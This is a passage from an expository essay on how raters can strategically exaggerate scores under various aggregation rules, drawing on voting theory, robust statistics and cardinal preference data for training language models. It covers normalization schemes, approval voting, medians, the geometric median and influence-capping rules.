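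Núñez and Laslier found a similar case with seven raters and scores of 0, 1 or 2, in which a middle score is the only best choice for two of the raters. These two value the three options at 0, 6 and 1, and score them 0, 2 and 1. The first and third options then tie on 6 points each, and the seventh rater's random choice decides whether the second joins the tie. If either of the two changed his score for the third option to 0 or 2, his expected utility would fall from 10/9 to 1, assuming that a fair draw settles ties. An earlier paper on the same subject, *Overstating*, adds that allowing more grades in small electorates doesn't much change which options can win.

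These exceptions all require at least three options. With only two replies, exaggerating the difference between them can never hurt the rater, however many raters there are.

### Limiting the total instead of the range

Range normalization limits each score separately. A rule could instead give each rater a fixed budget to divide among all the scores, so that a higher score for one option leaves less for the others. Smith lists two such rules alongside range voting, one that fixes the sum of a voter's scores and one that fixes the sum of the squares of those scores. The gain formula gives the best ballot under either budget, because only the limit on s changes.

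Suppose first that the absolute values of a rater's scores may add up to at most 1, and that he may give negative scores. Each point he puts on an option gains him the size of g for that option, so he puts the whole allowance on the option where g is furthest from zero. With equal tie chances, our rater gives his worst option −1 and the others 0. If the rule forbids negative scores, he puts everything on the option with the highest g, which is his favourite when tie chances are equal. Núñez and Laslier prove the corresponding result for cumulative voting, where each voter distributes a fixed number of points. In large electorates, it is strategically equivalent to plurality voting, where each voter names one option. Beliefs about who can win then matter a great deal, because under cumulative voting any option that beats or ties at least one rival in a head-to-head majority vote can win in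 some equilibrium, if enough people expect it to be a contender.

Now suppose the squares of the rater's scores may add up to at most 1. His gain is then largest when his scores are proportional to g, the vector of what an extra point on each option gains him. This is because the dot product of two vectors of fixed length is largest when they point in the same direction.

The table gives the best ballot under each limit for the rater with utilities 10, 7, 4 and 0. In the last three rows he thinks one near tie is ten times as likely as any other. The less likely ties have p = 1 so that the numbers stay whole.

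| Likeliest near tie | g for the four options | Each score between 0 and 1 | Absolute scores add up to 1 | Squared scores add up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equally likely | 19, 7, −5, −21 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, −1 | 0.64, 0.24, −0.17, −0.71 |
| First and second | 46, −20, −5, −21 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.84, −0.37, −0.09, −0.38 |
| Second and third | 19, 34, −32, −21 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.35, 0.62, −0.59, −0.38 |
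| Third and fourth | 19, 7, 31, −57 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, −1 | 0.28, 0.10, 0.46, −0.84 |

In the top row, the squared budget produces an honest ballot. Each score is the true utility minus 5.25, divided by 7.4, which changes only the zero and the unit. Under the other limits in the table, the rater does not reveal that his second option is closer in utility to the third than the third is to the fourth.

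Once each rater's scores are shifted to average zero, fixing their sum of squares amounts to dividing them by their standard deviation, which advocates call variance normalization. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* defends this, according to its abstract, as the method that most plausibly gives everyone an equal say. Range normalization is open to the objection that it gives raters an unequal say even when everyone is honest. A rater with scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0 has a standard deviation of 0.5, while one with scores of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 has 0.35. By this measure, the rater with black-and-white tastes has about 1.4 times as much influence on the totals.

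Dividing by the standard deviation also makes exaggeration costly. If our rater reports 1, 1, 0 and 0 instead of 1, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, his standard deviation rises from 0.37 to 0.5, and the gap between his best and worst options shrinks from 2.7 to 2 after the division. He buys influence over the middle options with influence over the outer ones. (Quadratic voting, one of the schemes that charge for strong answers, has the same arithmetic.)

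*Comparing Utilities* says that variance normalization is strategyproof if everyone agrees on how probable the options are. The gain formula suggests one way to make this exact. Let q(a) be the agreed probability that a wins, weight means and variances by q, and suppose that the chance of a near tie between a and b is proportional to q(a) × q(b). Then g(a) is proportional to q(a) × (u(a) − mean u), and the rater's gain is proportional to the covariance between his scores and his true utilities. If his variance is fixed, that covariance is largest when he reports his true utilities, up to a choice of zero and unit.

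If he disagrees with the official probabilities, honesty is no longer his best strategy, and the lower rows of the table show how badly his ratings can then misrepresent his preferences. When the likely race is between his second and third options, he scores the second above his favourite and the third below the reply he likes least. Range normalization would have kept 1, 1, 0, 0 in that row, which conceals two of his preferences but reverses none. The post reports a warning from Jameson Quinn, a specialist in voting theory, that raters rarely share beliefs and that the resulting strategic voting is particularly bad. It doesn't give his full reasoning, but these reversals would be a good reason for the warning. The post's author tentatively favours range normalization.

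### Averaging a single number

So far the scores have been used to choose a winner. Galton's jurors wanted a single figure instead, and a rater who has an ideal figure in mind can report a number beyond it. *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation* (Renault and Trannoy, 2011) analyses what happens when everyone reports a number between 0 and 1, the result is the average, and each rater wants that average as close as possible to their ideal point.

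Suppose three raters have ideal points of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. If they report them honestly, the average is 0.5. The first rater wants a lower average and reports 0, while the third wants a higher one and reports 1. The average is then about 0.47, still too high for the second rater, who can bring it to exactly 0.4 by reporting 0.2. Now nobody wants to change their report, because the first can't go below 0, the third can't go above 1, and the second has the average they want.

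Renault and Trannoy show that this game always has an equilibrium and that its result is unique. When n raters have equal weight, the result is the median of their n ideal points and the fixed numbers 1/n, 2/n, ..., (n − 1)/n. For the three raters, the median of 0.2, 0.4, 0.9, 1/3 and 2/3 is 0.4. Everyone whose ideal is above the result reports 1 and everyone whose ideal is below it reports 0, so only a rater whose ideal equals the result may report something in between. Groups can't do better by colluding. Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that a median with fixed numbers added is strategyproof when everyone has a single ideal point. An organiser could therefore ask for the ideal points, apply the median formula, and reach 0.4 without anyone misreporting.

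The choice of range affects who gains. The five jurors who favoured £100, £110, £120, £130 and £150 have an honest average of £122. If the court accepts figures from £0 to £200, the formula gives £120. If the ceiling is £1,000, it gives £150, because the juror who wants £150 writes £750, the other four write zero, and he gets the award he wanted. The jurors' ideals now lie near the bottom of the scale, so there is far more room to pull the average up than down. A common range does little to equalize influence if it is much wider than the spread of opinion.

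In a large group at equilibrium, almost everyone reports 0 or 1, and the raters who report 1 are those whose ideals are above the result. Since the result is the average report, it is the number y for which a share y of the raters have ideals above y. Renault and Trannoy use this to show that if the honest average is m, the strategic result lies between 1 − √(1 − m) and √m. For an honest average of 0.5, that is between 0.29 and 0.71, an error of at most 0.21. For an honest average of 0.1, the result can be as high as 0.32, more than three times too large.

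A median can be further from the honest average than that. If 51% of raters want 0 and 49% want 1, the median is 0. The honest average is 0.49, and so is the strategic average, because nobody has room to exaggerate. Renault and Trannoy find that, for honest averages between 0.25 and 0.75, the range of possible strategic averages lies entirely inside the range of possible medians. But the median is sometimes closer to the honest average. In one of their examples, 60% of raters have ideals spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, and the other 40% want 0.4. The honest average is 0.28, the median is 0.33, and the strategic average is 0.4.

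Some tax systems work like this game, with taxpayers weighted by what they pay. French firms owe a training tax and may choose which schools receive it. They can divide the money, but Renault and Trannoy observe that firms, especially small ones, typically give it all to one school. The theory predicts this, though a small firm may also choose a single school to avoid extra paperwork.

Regression on ratings computes an average rating for each reply. A rater who wants a reply to get a particular reward is playing the averaging game on Nvidia's scale from 0 to 4. A rater who only wants his favourite reply to beat another has no ideal point to overshoot, and his best ratings are 4 for the favourite and 0 for the other.

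### Dividing goods

Exaggeration has a more orderly result when people divide goods among themselves. In Sobel (2001), *Manipulation of preferences and relative utilitarianism*, each person reports a utility function over several goods, which must rise with the amounts he receives and show diminishing returns. Relative utilitarianism then picks the division that maximizes the sum of the normalized utilities. Sobel shows that the equilibria of this reporting game include the market outcomes that would arise, given the true utilities, if everyone had the same income and prices balanced supply and demand. (These market outcomes are "constrained", meaning roughly that nobody may ask for more of a good than exists.) Under further conditions, they are the only equilibria in which people don't randomize.

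Suppose Ann and Ben share a cake, divided to maximize the sum of their reported utilities. Ann's true utility for a share x is x, and Ben's is √x, so both already range from 0 for nothing to 1 for the whole cake. If both are honest, Ann gets three quarters, because a quarter is enough to give Ben half of his maximum utility. Ben can get more by claiming that his utility rises steadily to 1 at half the cake and then stays flat. If Ann makes the same claim, they get half each.

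Neither can then do better. To take more than half, Ann would have to report that each extra crumb beyond the halfway point is worth at least as much to her as Ben loses by giving it up, which is a rate of 2 per cake. With diminishing returns, every earlier crumb must be worth at least as much to her, so her utility would exceed 1, which normalization doesn't allow. Equal incomes would also buy each of them half.

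In an equal-income market with several goods, people still get more of the goods they prefer. Nobody would rather have another person's bundle, because everyone could have bought it with the same income. Raters of a shared chatbot, however, all get the same policy, and a rater who dislikes its replies can't trade them for others.

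## The case for cardinal ratings even when raters exaggerate

If strategic raters use only the ends of a scale, a slider from 0 to 100 gives a developer no more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. People who favour cardinal feedback can accept this, but they answer that a thumbs-up still depends on how much the rater likes the reply, and that rankings omit this intensity even when everyone is honest.

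### What an extreme ballot reveals

When every near tie is equally likely, the rater with utilities 10, 7, 4 and 0 gives a 1 to the two replies above his average of 5.25. A rater with utilities 10, 4, 3 and 0 ranks the replies in the same order, but his average is 4.25, so he gives a 1 only to his favourite. The two ballots differ because the first rater likes his second choice more.

A single ballot is weak evidence, since it also depends on which race the rater expects to be close. Among many raters these expectations can partly cancel out. Suppose a rater values three replies at 1, v and 0. Call p the chance of a near tie between his first and second choices, and q the chance of one between his second and third. Each point he gives to the second choice gains him q × v and costs him p × (1 − v), so he approves it if

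v > p / (p + q).

The right-hand side is his threshold. If raters' thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1 regardless of their tastes, a reply worth 0.7 to the people who rank it second gets a 1 from 70% of them. The totals then come close to those from honest normalized scores, even though nobody has given an honest middle score. Real thresholds won't be spread so evenly, but as long as they vary, better-liked second choices tend to get more approvals.

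In *The welfare consequences of strategic behaviour under approval and plurality voting*, Lehtinen (2008) simulated elections with 2,001 voters and three candidates, running 2,000 elections for each combination of settings. Each voter got a random utility between 0 and 1 for each candidate and their own noisy forecast of the vote shares. Strategic voters used the forecast to estimate the chances of near ties, and approved every candidate they expected to benefit from approving. Sincere voters ignored the forecast and approved every candidate whose utility was above their average for the three.

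In some settings he made candidate A a well-liked second choice and candidate C a poorly liked one, without changing anyone's ranking. At the extreme, voters who ranked A second placed A, on average, three quarters of the way up from their worst candidate to their best, compared with one half for B and one quarter for C. When the forecasts were noisy and covered only first choices, about 87% of the strategic voters who ranked A second approved A, compared with 50% for B and 12% for C. So the strategic ballots still reflected how much voters liked their second choices.

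Lehtinen scored each rule by its utilitarian efficiency, the percentage of elections won by the candidate with the highest total utility. A winner who falls just short of the highest total counts as a failure, the same as one who falls far short. Approval voting had high efficiency whether voters were strategic or sincere, and it beat plurality voting. Strategic voting improved plurality voting's results because voters who thought their favourite had no chance switched to their second choice, and did so more often when they liked that candidate.

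Some of approval voting's lead came from the unrealistic assumption that plurality voters would abandon their favourite for a candidate barely better than the worst. When Lehtinen let them switch only to a second choice worth at least 0.2 on their own scale, and gave them information about how strongly others felt, the two rules performed almost equally well. Without that information, plurality still did clearly worse, so the case for approval voting is stronger when voters know little about the strength of each other's preferences.

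More information could also make approval voting worse. When the forecasts covered sincere second approvals as well as first choices, C's supporters could see that C would lose. Their p fell almost to zero, which lowered their thresholds, so nearly all of them approved their second choice however little they liked it. B then sometimes beat A. Efficiency was also lower in electorates of 21 voters, which are closer in size to a panel of annotators.

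### When only one side is strategic

In those elections, either all voters were strategic or none were. *Behavioral Heterogeneity Under Approval and Plurality Voting* (Lehtinen, 2010) mixed strategic and non-strategic voters. Approval voting still did reasonably well when a random half of the voters were strategic, but it could fail badly when the strategic voters shared a favourite.

Suppose 100 raters hold each of the six possible rankings of A, B and C. All raters approve their favourite, and honest raters also approve their second choice 80% of the time if it is A, 50% if it is B and 20% if it is C. If all raters are honest, A wins with 360 approvals, ahead of B with 300 and C with 240. But if the 200 raters who like B best approve only B, A loses 80 approvals and B wins by 300 to 280.

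When Lehtinen let only B's supporters vote strategically, B almost always won the elections in which A was the well-liked second choice. B's supporters gained at the expense of the other voters, so they had no reason to stop. Under plurality voting, voters who lowered total utility by voting strategically usually hurt themselves too, for instance by abandoning a favourite who could have won.

Lehtinen had expected approval voting to be the more robust rule, but he concluded that it counts against approval voting if some groups are more willing than others to vote strategically. He saw no particular reason for strategic voters to be concentrated on one side. With chatbot feedback there could easily be a reason, since a campaign group might tell its members how to rate.

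### How often lying pays

The economist Green-Armytage (2013), in *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, studied how often some group of voters could get a result that all its members prefer by voting insincerely. One of his sources was the American National Election Studies, in which survey respondents rated politicians from 0 to 100. He treated these ratings as honest and built imaginary contests from them. The table gives the share of contests that a group could manipulate. (Hare is the ranking rule that repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices.)

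| Rule | Three candidates | Six candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Hare | 3% | 22% |
| Plurality | 29% | 70% |
| Borda count | 55% | 92% |
| Approval voting | 58% | 88% |
| Range voting | 59% | 93% |

Approval and range voting are among the most vulnerable rules he tested. They are easy to manipulate because everyone who prefers a challenger to the honest winner can give the challenger 1 and every other candidate 0. The Borda count is about as vulnerable, and it also did badly on Balinski and Laraki's measure.

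These figures measure how often voters could gain by lying, while Lehtinen's measure how often the best candidate wins, and a rule can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In one of Green-Armytage's examples, 49% of voters favour a right-of-center candidate, 48% a left-of-center one, and 3% a left-wing one. The left-wing candidate's supporters rank the left-of-center candidate second, and if they vote for that candidate instead of their favourite, the left-of-center candidate wins a plurality vote with 51%. The election counts as manipulable, even though a majority prefers the new winner to the right-of-center candidate.

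Green-Armytage also assumes that the strategic groups know everyone's preferences and that the other side doesn't respond. He leaves open how often people would use these opportunities to vote strategically and how total utility would change if they did. His figures are most worrying in one-sided cases like Lehtinen's, where one group votes strategically while everyone else votes honestly.

A weakness of Lehtinen's measure is that it requires adding utilities across people. Lehtinen (2015), in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, answers that the comparison between people is part of the simulated utilities, not the voting rules, so no rule gets an unfair advantage as long as every rule is tested on the same utilities. This is a good answer for comparing rules, but a developer who combines real ratings still has to choose a unit for each rater.

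Supporters of rankings can cite *Statistical evaluation of voting rules* (Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman, 2016), which tested 54 rules for efficiency and resistance to strategy. Most rules had very similar efficiency, though a few, such as plurality, did poorly. Hare and a hybrid of Hare with head-to-head majority votes resisted strategy best among the non-dictatorial rules, and both use rankings. If typical decisions resemble these elections, a developer loses little by collecting rankings and choosing a good rule.

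### What rankings can lose when everyone is honest

Rules that do well on average can still fail badly in particular cases. Computer scientists measure this danger by a rule's distortion, which is the largest possible value of

(total utility of the best option) / (total utility of the chosen option)

over all ballots and all utilities that fit them. A distortion of 1 would mean that the rule always finds the best option.

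Kahng, Latifian and Shah, in *Voting with Intensive Preferences*, assume that each rater's utilities add up to 1. In an arrangement like one the paper uses in a proof, nine raters rank ten replies. Each rater has a different favourite, R1 to R9, and all nine put the tenth reply, S, second.

If the rule picks S, the raters may in fact care only about their favourites, in which case S is worth nothing to anyone and the ratio is infinite. If the rule picks R1, the first rater may in fact value all ten replies equally, at 0.1 each, while each of the others splits his utility evenly between his favourite and S. R1 then has a total utility of 0.1 and S has 4.1, which is 41 times as much. The same can happen if the rule picks any other rater's favourite.

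With m options, the lowest possible distortion grows in proportion to m² for a rule that always names a single winner, but only in proportion to the square root of m for a rule that may choose by lottery.

Kahng and colleagues let raters add a mark that means "much more than" between adjacent options in their rankings. The mark means that the lower option is worth at most α times as much to the rater as the higher one, where α is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Suppose α is one half and the first rater marks every step in his ranking. R1 must then be worth at least 0.5 to him, and S's total can be at most 8.5 times R1's. A rule that ignores the marks has no way to distinguish R1 from the other favourites, so it might pick R2, and S's total could then be 39 times R2's.

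The price of ignorance is the factor by which a rule's distortion can rise when the rule ignores such marks. For a fixed α below 1, Kahng and colleagues show that it grows at least in proportion to m for rules that name a single winner, and in proportion to the square root of m if lotteries are allowed. So using even a few marks can greatly reduce distortion if they come from the right raters.

If marking is voluntary, however, the worst case doesn't improve, because raters may not mark anything. Compulsory marking doesn't reduce the rate at which distortion grows for lotteries, and whether it does so for single winners is an open question. Strong preferences sometimes help even without marks. If every rater values their second choice at no more than α times their favourite, the distortion of plurality voting grows only like α²m² + 1, even though it uses only first choices.

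Kahng and colleagues also leave strategy to future work, but it is a problem in the nine-rater example. If the other eight raters learn that marks help a favourite win, they can mark every step too. The rule then can't distinguish between the nine favourites, just as it couldn't before anyone used marks.

Distortion also assumes the worst-case utilities consistent with the ballots. In *Statistical utilitarianism*, Pivato (2013) shows that in large populations with certain statistical regularities, the Borda count and approval voting can often find an option with the highest total utility or close to it. In *Condorcet Meets Bentham*, Pivato (2014) gives conditions under which an option that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote also has the highest total utility. These results are less reassuring for reward training because preference datasets typically contain only one comparison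 of any given pair of replies, as Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*.

### Trade-offs between prompts

Whitfill and Slocum's main argument applies even when raters agree. Suppose one model gives safer advice about painkillers and another writes better birthday poems, and the two are otherwise identical. Two developers agree on which reply to each prompt is better, but one cares more about the advice and the other about the poems. If each developer compares replies prompt by prompt, they will produce exactly the same data, however many comparisons they make. Any training method will then choose the same model for both, and one of them will get the model they like less. So a method that uses only such comparisons can't always find the model its developer prefers.

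Bradley–Terry rewards don't measure how strongly raters prefer one reply to another, because they reflect how reliably raters choose it. In an example from Whitfill and Slocum, nearly everyone would prefer a reply without an obvious spelling mistake to the same reply with one, and nearly everyone would prefer accurate medical advice to dangerous advice. The fitted reward differences would be about equally large in the two cases.

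The theorem covers only comparisons between replies to the same prompt. A developer could also ask whether improving the reply to one prompt matters more than improving the reply to another, and the answer would still be ordinal. The theorem therefore shows that developers need information that connects prompts, which numerical ratings provide but some rankings could too.

Whitfill and Slocum had five labelers compare more than 25,000 pairs of replies and state the most they would pay to get the better reply instead of the worse one. For part of the data, the labelers instead valued improvements relative to a reference improvement worth 1. They reported that giving these values took roughly 6% to 10% longer than a plain comparison. Replacing a spreadsheet error message with a real answer about data structures was valued at 6.34, while a more formal and informative explanation of "nuclear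 family" was valued at 0.13.

They then compared two ways of training a language model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses plain comparisons and no separate reward model. Their cardinal version instead minimizes the squared error between the reward gap implied by the model and the stated sum. On pairs kept out of training, its squared error in predicting the sums was 55.92% lower than DPO's. This suggests that the sums contain information that plain comparisons miss, but the test favours the cardinal version, because only that version was trained to minimize this error.

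A more independent test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for labelers to say which model they preferred overall. In 401 cases, the cardinal method favored a model the labeler liked at least as much as the alternative 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the ordinal method. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the cardinal method did so 91.7% of the time and the ordinal method 33.3%. Whitfill and Slocum had piloted several versions of this experiment and expanded the one that looked promising, so the results may somewhat overstate the cardinal method's advantage.

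They also trained a seven-billion-parameter model on the collected data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sorted the test pairs by whether they differed in substance or in style.

| Measure | Ordinal training | Cardinal training |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the reply the labeler preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by the stated sums | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
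| Same, pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The cardinal version did worse on style and somewhat better on substance, consistent with the sums the labelers gave. The Arena-Hard gain is large in relative terms, but the starting score was very low, and Whitfill and Slocum report no margins of error for these figures. The two versions were almost level on tests of knowledge and reasoning. In a separate simulation, where a reward model supplied exact preference strengths, the cardinal version's average reward was 50% higher. This shows how useful accurate strengths could be, but the simulation didn't test whether people would supply them.

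None of these experiments tests strategic exaggeration. The labelers stated sums of money but never paid them. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which stated and real payments usually differ little, but people who value a product in a survey aren't competing with anyone. The labelers earned about $15 an hour, with bonuses for agreement, and had no evident stake in the resulting model.

The paper also models the preference of a single developer, so conflict between raters doesn't arise.

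Suppose these labelers did disagree about alcohol warnings. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's sums by their standard deviation, so a labeler gains nothing by multiplying every sum by ten. He could still concentrate his influence on the warnings. If he has 5,000 judgments of equal size, half in each direction, he could state sums near zero for 4,950 of them, and the 50 about warnings would count ten times as much as before. He would give up nearly all his influence over the rest, but he may not mind that.

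## Aggregation rules that cap or ignore overstatement

A labeler who saves nearly all his influence for alcohol warnings does so because the aggregation formula rewards it. Researchers in robust aggregation change the formula rather than trying to change the raters. Some of their rules give an overstated number no more effect than an honest one. Others let overstatement affect the result but limit how far one person can move it.

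### The median of a single score

Galton liked the median because cranks can't move it far. It also removes the reason to overstate. Suppose the members of the jury favour £100, £110, £120, £130 and £150. If the court averages their figures, the last juror can raise the award to the £150 he wants by writing £290. If it takes the median, the award is £120 whether he writes £150 or £290, because both are above the median. He can change the award only by writing less than £120, which lowers it.

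This works in general because, once the other four figures are fixed, the last juror can only move the award within a range, here £110 to £120. If he writes a figure in that range, it becomes the award. If he writes anything lower, the award is £110, and anything higher makes it £120. So if he likes an award less the further it lies from his ideal on either side, he can't do better than to write his true ideal.

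This is the idea behind Moulin's 1980 result. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, point out that exaggeration can still work when the number of raters is even. If two raters want 0 and 1 and the rule takes the midpoint, the first can report −1 and move the result from 0.5 to 0. Moulin's remedy is to add a fictitious rater with a fixed score, so that there is a single middle value.

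The argument also requires each rater's preferences to have a single peak, meaning that his satisfaction only falls as the result moves away from his ideal. Suppose five raters set the number of sentences in a warning. Two raters want none, two want two sentences, and the fifth wants four. The fifth would rather have no warning than a short one, because he thinks a short one reassures readers without informing them. If he honestly reports four, the median is two, so he does better by reporting zero, which lowers the median to zero and removes the warning.

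A *safe manipulation* is a lie that can't leave a rater worse off, given what he knows. *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026) shows that, with an odd number n of raters, safely manipulating the median requires knowing at least (n + 1)/2 of the other reports, which is three in this example. If the fifth rater knew only about the two zeros, his lie might prevent a four-sentence warning that he and the other two raters wanted.

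### The price of ignoring intensity

Suppose 100 raters say how much better or worse a chatbot feature makes the system for them. Sixty value it at −1 and forty at +2. The mean is

0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 2 = +0.2,

and the median is −1. A developer who follows the mean keeps the feature, and one who follows the median removes it. Removing it costs the minority 80 points in total and gains the majority 60. The median would still be −1 if each of the forty valued the feature at +200.

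The loss is real if the ratings are honest, but it is smaller if they aren't. On a scale from −2 to +2, the majority can exaggerate too. If everyone moves to the end of the scale on his own side, the mean is −0.4, and the feature goes anyway. The minority wins under the mean only while the majority stays honest. With only two options, the feature or no feature, every strategyproof rule has to ignore intensity, so the median is no worse than its strategyproof rivals in this respect. (Researchers have adapted the median to reward learning, which a later section covers.)

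The median can also be unstable when raters are almost evenly split. If 51 raters answer −1 and 50 answer +2, the median is −1. If one of the 51 switches to +2, the median jumps to +2.

### Electing by median grade

In majority judgment, a voting rule created by Balinski and Laraki, each rater gives every option a grade from a common list such as "great, good, average, poor, terrible", and the option with the highest median grade wins. To break a tie, the organizer drops one median grade from each tied option and compares the new medians, repeating this until they differ (*Level-strategyproof Belief Aggregation Mechanisms*, 2021).

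*Why Majority Judgement is not yet the solution for political elections* (2023), despite its title, gives a good argument for using the median as a group's grade. A majority would reject any higher grade, and at least half the raters would reject any lower one.

In the example below, five raters grade two replies from 0 to 10.

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Rater 5 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
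| Reply A | 9 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Reply B | 7 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 9 | 7 |

Reply A's median has a manipulability score of 6 on Balinski and Laraki's measure, because three raters could raise the median by changing their grades and three could lower it. An average would have a score of 10, the maximum for five raters. The three who could raise A's median graded the reply 6 or lower, so none of them thinks the median is too low.

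But raters may care more about which reply wins than about its grade. In this example, reply B wins with a median of 7 to A's 6. Rater 1 prefers A, and if he lowers his grade for B from 7 to 0, B's median falls to 5 and A wins. Majority judgment responds to how far apart a rater places two options, which no strategyproof rule can do, so some manipulation of this kind was inevitable. *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions* (2011) describes the method as strategyproof "in a limited case". The guarantee is better suited to a wine jury that wants accurate grades on the labels than to raters who support rival replies.

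Majority judgment still gives raters fewer chances to gain by exaggerating than an average does. Rater 2 also prefers A, but he already grades B below its median and A above its median, so he can't change either median by exaggerating. If the rule added up the grades, B would win by 34 to 29, and either rater 1 or rater 2 could make A win on his own by giving A 10 and B 0.

### The geometric median

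A rater may have a preferred value for each of a chatbot's many settings. Together, these values form a point in a space with one dimension per setting. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the raters' points. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe it as a tug of war in which every rater pulls the result towards his own point with a force of 1, however far away it is, until the pulls cancel.

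When the rule is an average, a rater's influence grows with the distance of the point they report, so one rater can move the result anywhere by reporting a distant enough point. Even a colluding minority can't move the geometric median arbitrarily far. But in two or more dimensions, a rater can still change the direction in which their report pulls the result.

Suppose three raters choose the length of a chatbot's replies and the prominence of its warnings. The first wants both at 0. The second wants replies so long that he always pushes for greater length alone. The third wants length at 0 and warnings at 1.

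| Third rater's report for warnings | Resulting length | Resulting warnings | Distance from his ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (honest) | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 1.5 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 1.50 | 1.00 |

El-Mhamdi and colleagues calculate that, in this arrangement, he ends up about 1.15 times as far from his ideal if he is honest as he would with the best lie. If he overstates too much, he ends up worse off than if he had been honest.

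They also prove that this factor has no upper limit, so honesty can leave a rater arbitrarily many times as far from his ideal point as his best lie would. The factor can become very large when the other raters' points lie almost on a line. Suppose the other raters disagree strongly about length but hardly at all about warnings. While the result lies between the two camps, their pulls towards longer and shorter replies nearly cancel, so one more pull easily changes the length. Changing the level of warnings is much harder, because all the other raters pull it back to the level they agree on. A rater who wants to change both settings therefore does better by reporting a point closer to the line, as if he cared mainly about length.

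The factor makes the problem look worse than it usually is. Whether a rater answers honestly or tells the best lie, the result falls within the region that one rater can reach, which is tiny in a large group. The factor can be very large only if the rater's ideal is already close to that region. El-Mhamdi and colleagues add that the ideal must be in a very precise location, so strong incentives to lie are unlikely in practice.

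They are more worried about what happens when everyone responds. Strategic raters shift their reports towards the most polarized dimension, which makes the reports fall even closer to a line and gives others a stronger incentive to do the same. The paper calls this a "vicious cycle" that could leave raters ignoring every other dimension. This argument extends the proof informally, and the paper doesn't simulate the cycle or show where it would stop.

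If the other raters' reports are independent draws from one smooth distribution in at least five dimensions, then with enough raters the factor almost certainly stays below a limit. That limit depends on how unevenly the others resist movement in different directions. If they resist equally in every direction, the limit is 1 and lying gains essentially nothing. If resistance is four times as strong in the strongest direction as in the weakest, the paper's formulas put the limit between 1.25 and 4. If it is 100 times as strong, the limit is between about 5 and 100. These limits depend on raters' reports rather than their beliefs, so the escalation just described would weaken the guarantee.

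In a small test, El-Mhamdi and colleagues drew the ideal points of 500,000 honest voters from a two-dimensional bell curve, then added a strategic group that shared one ideal point and held 1% of the voting power. They searched a grid for the false report that helped the group most. The group gained more from lying as the cloud of honest points became more elongated.

One remedy is to rescale the dimensions before computing the geometric median, so that exaggerating along the polarized dimension has less effect. With the right rescaling, raters do best by reporting honestly in the limit of many raters. The paper leaves open whether such a rescaling always exists and how to compute it. The rescaling also has to match what a rater cares about, and different raters may care about different dimensions.

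Another option is to take the ordinary median separately in each dimension, which is strategyproof for individuals but not for groups. It can produce a combination nobody wants. Suppose three raters divide a budget among three projects, and each gives everything to a different one. Each project's shares are then 100%, 0% and 0%, so its median is zero and no project gets any money. The geometric median gives each project a third of the budget.

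### Limiting how far one rater can move a score

Most items on a large platform get scores from very few people. If only one person has rated a reply, the median is that person's score. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, therefore propose limiting each rater's influence, a property they call Lipschitz resilience. A rule is L-Lipschitz resilient if deleting one rater's scores never changes any option's result by more than L. A group of F dishonest raters can then move a result by at most F × L. The cap applies to each account, so a person who opens ten accounts can move a result by up to 10 × L.

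The mean fails this test because a single rater can write any number. The median fails too, because one more rater can make it jump from one camp to the other when opinion is evenly split. To prevent this, Allouah and colleagues add a term to the sum of distances that the median minimizes. Their quadratically regularized median is the number z that minimizes

z² / (2L) + sum over raters of |z − score|.

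The first term acts like a spring that pulls the result towards zero. Each rater pulls with a force of 1, as before, and the spring pulls back with a force of z/L. Starting from zero, the result therefore moves to

L × (number of raters above it − number below it),

unless it reaches somebody's score first. With L = 0.1, a lone rater who scores a reply at 5 moves it only to 0.1. If 51 raters say −1 and 49 say +2, the result is −0.2, and if one of the 51 changes sides, it moves to 0 instead of jumping to +2. In the 60/40 example it is −1, the same as the ordinary median.

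The argument about the jurors still holds. With the other scores fixed, a rater's report selects the reply's score from an interval, which is now at most 2L long. A rater who wants that score to be close to his own value therefore has no reason to misreport his value. The drawback is that replies with few ratings get scores near zero, even if all their raters agree.

Allouah and colleagues also want a rule that can return the mean. Their Lipschitz-robustified mean first finds a regularized median, using L/4 in place of L. It then clips all scores to within L × n/4 of that median, where n is the number of raters, and averages them. The range can widen as n grows because each rater has a smaller share of the average. If all scores lie between −Δ and Δ, the rule returns the exact mean once n reaches 8Δ/L, without knowing Δ in advance. For scores between −2 and +2 and L = 0.1, the threshold is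 160 raters.

With 160 raters split 60/40 as before, the centre is −0.8 and the allowed range runs from −4.8 to 3.2.

| What the raters write | Result |
|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 0.20 |
| One rater from the minority writes a million | 0.21 |
| The whole minority writes a million | 0.68 |
| Both sides write a million, positive or negative | −1.60 |

The cap makes one person's exaggeration nearly harmless, but it doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate. If a whole camp overstates, the result shifts a lot, and if both camps do, the majority wins and intensity again has no effect. A developer who wants to respect the minority's stronger feelings needs most of the majority to report honestly.

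### Why each rater's scale can't be set separately

Raters may also use different scales. Range normalization corrects for this if every rater scores every option, but it can fail completely if raters score different subsets, even when they are all honest and agree.

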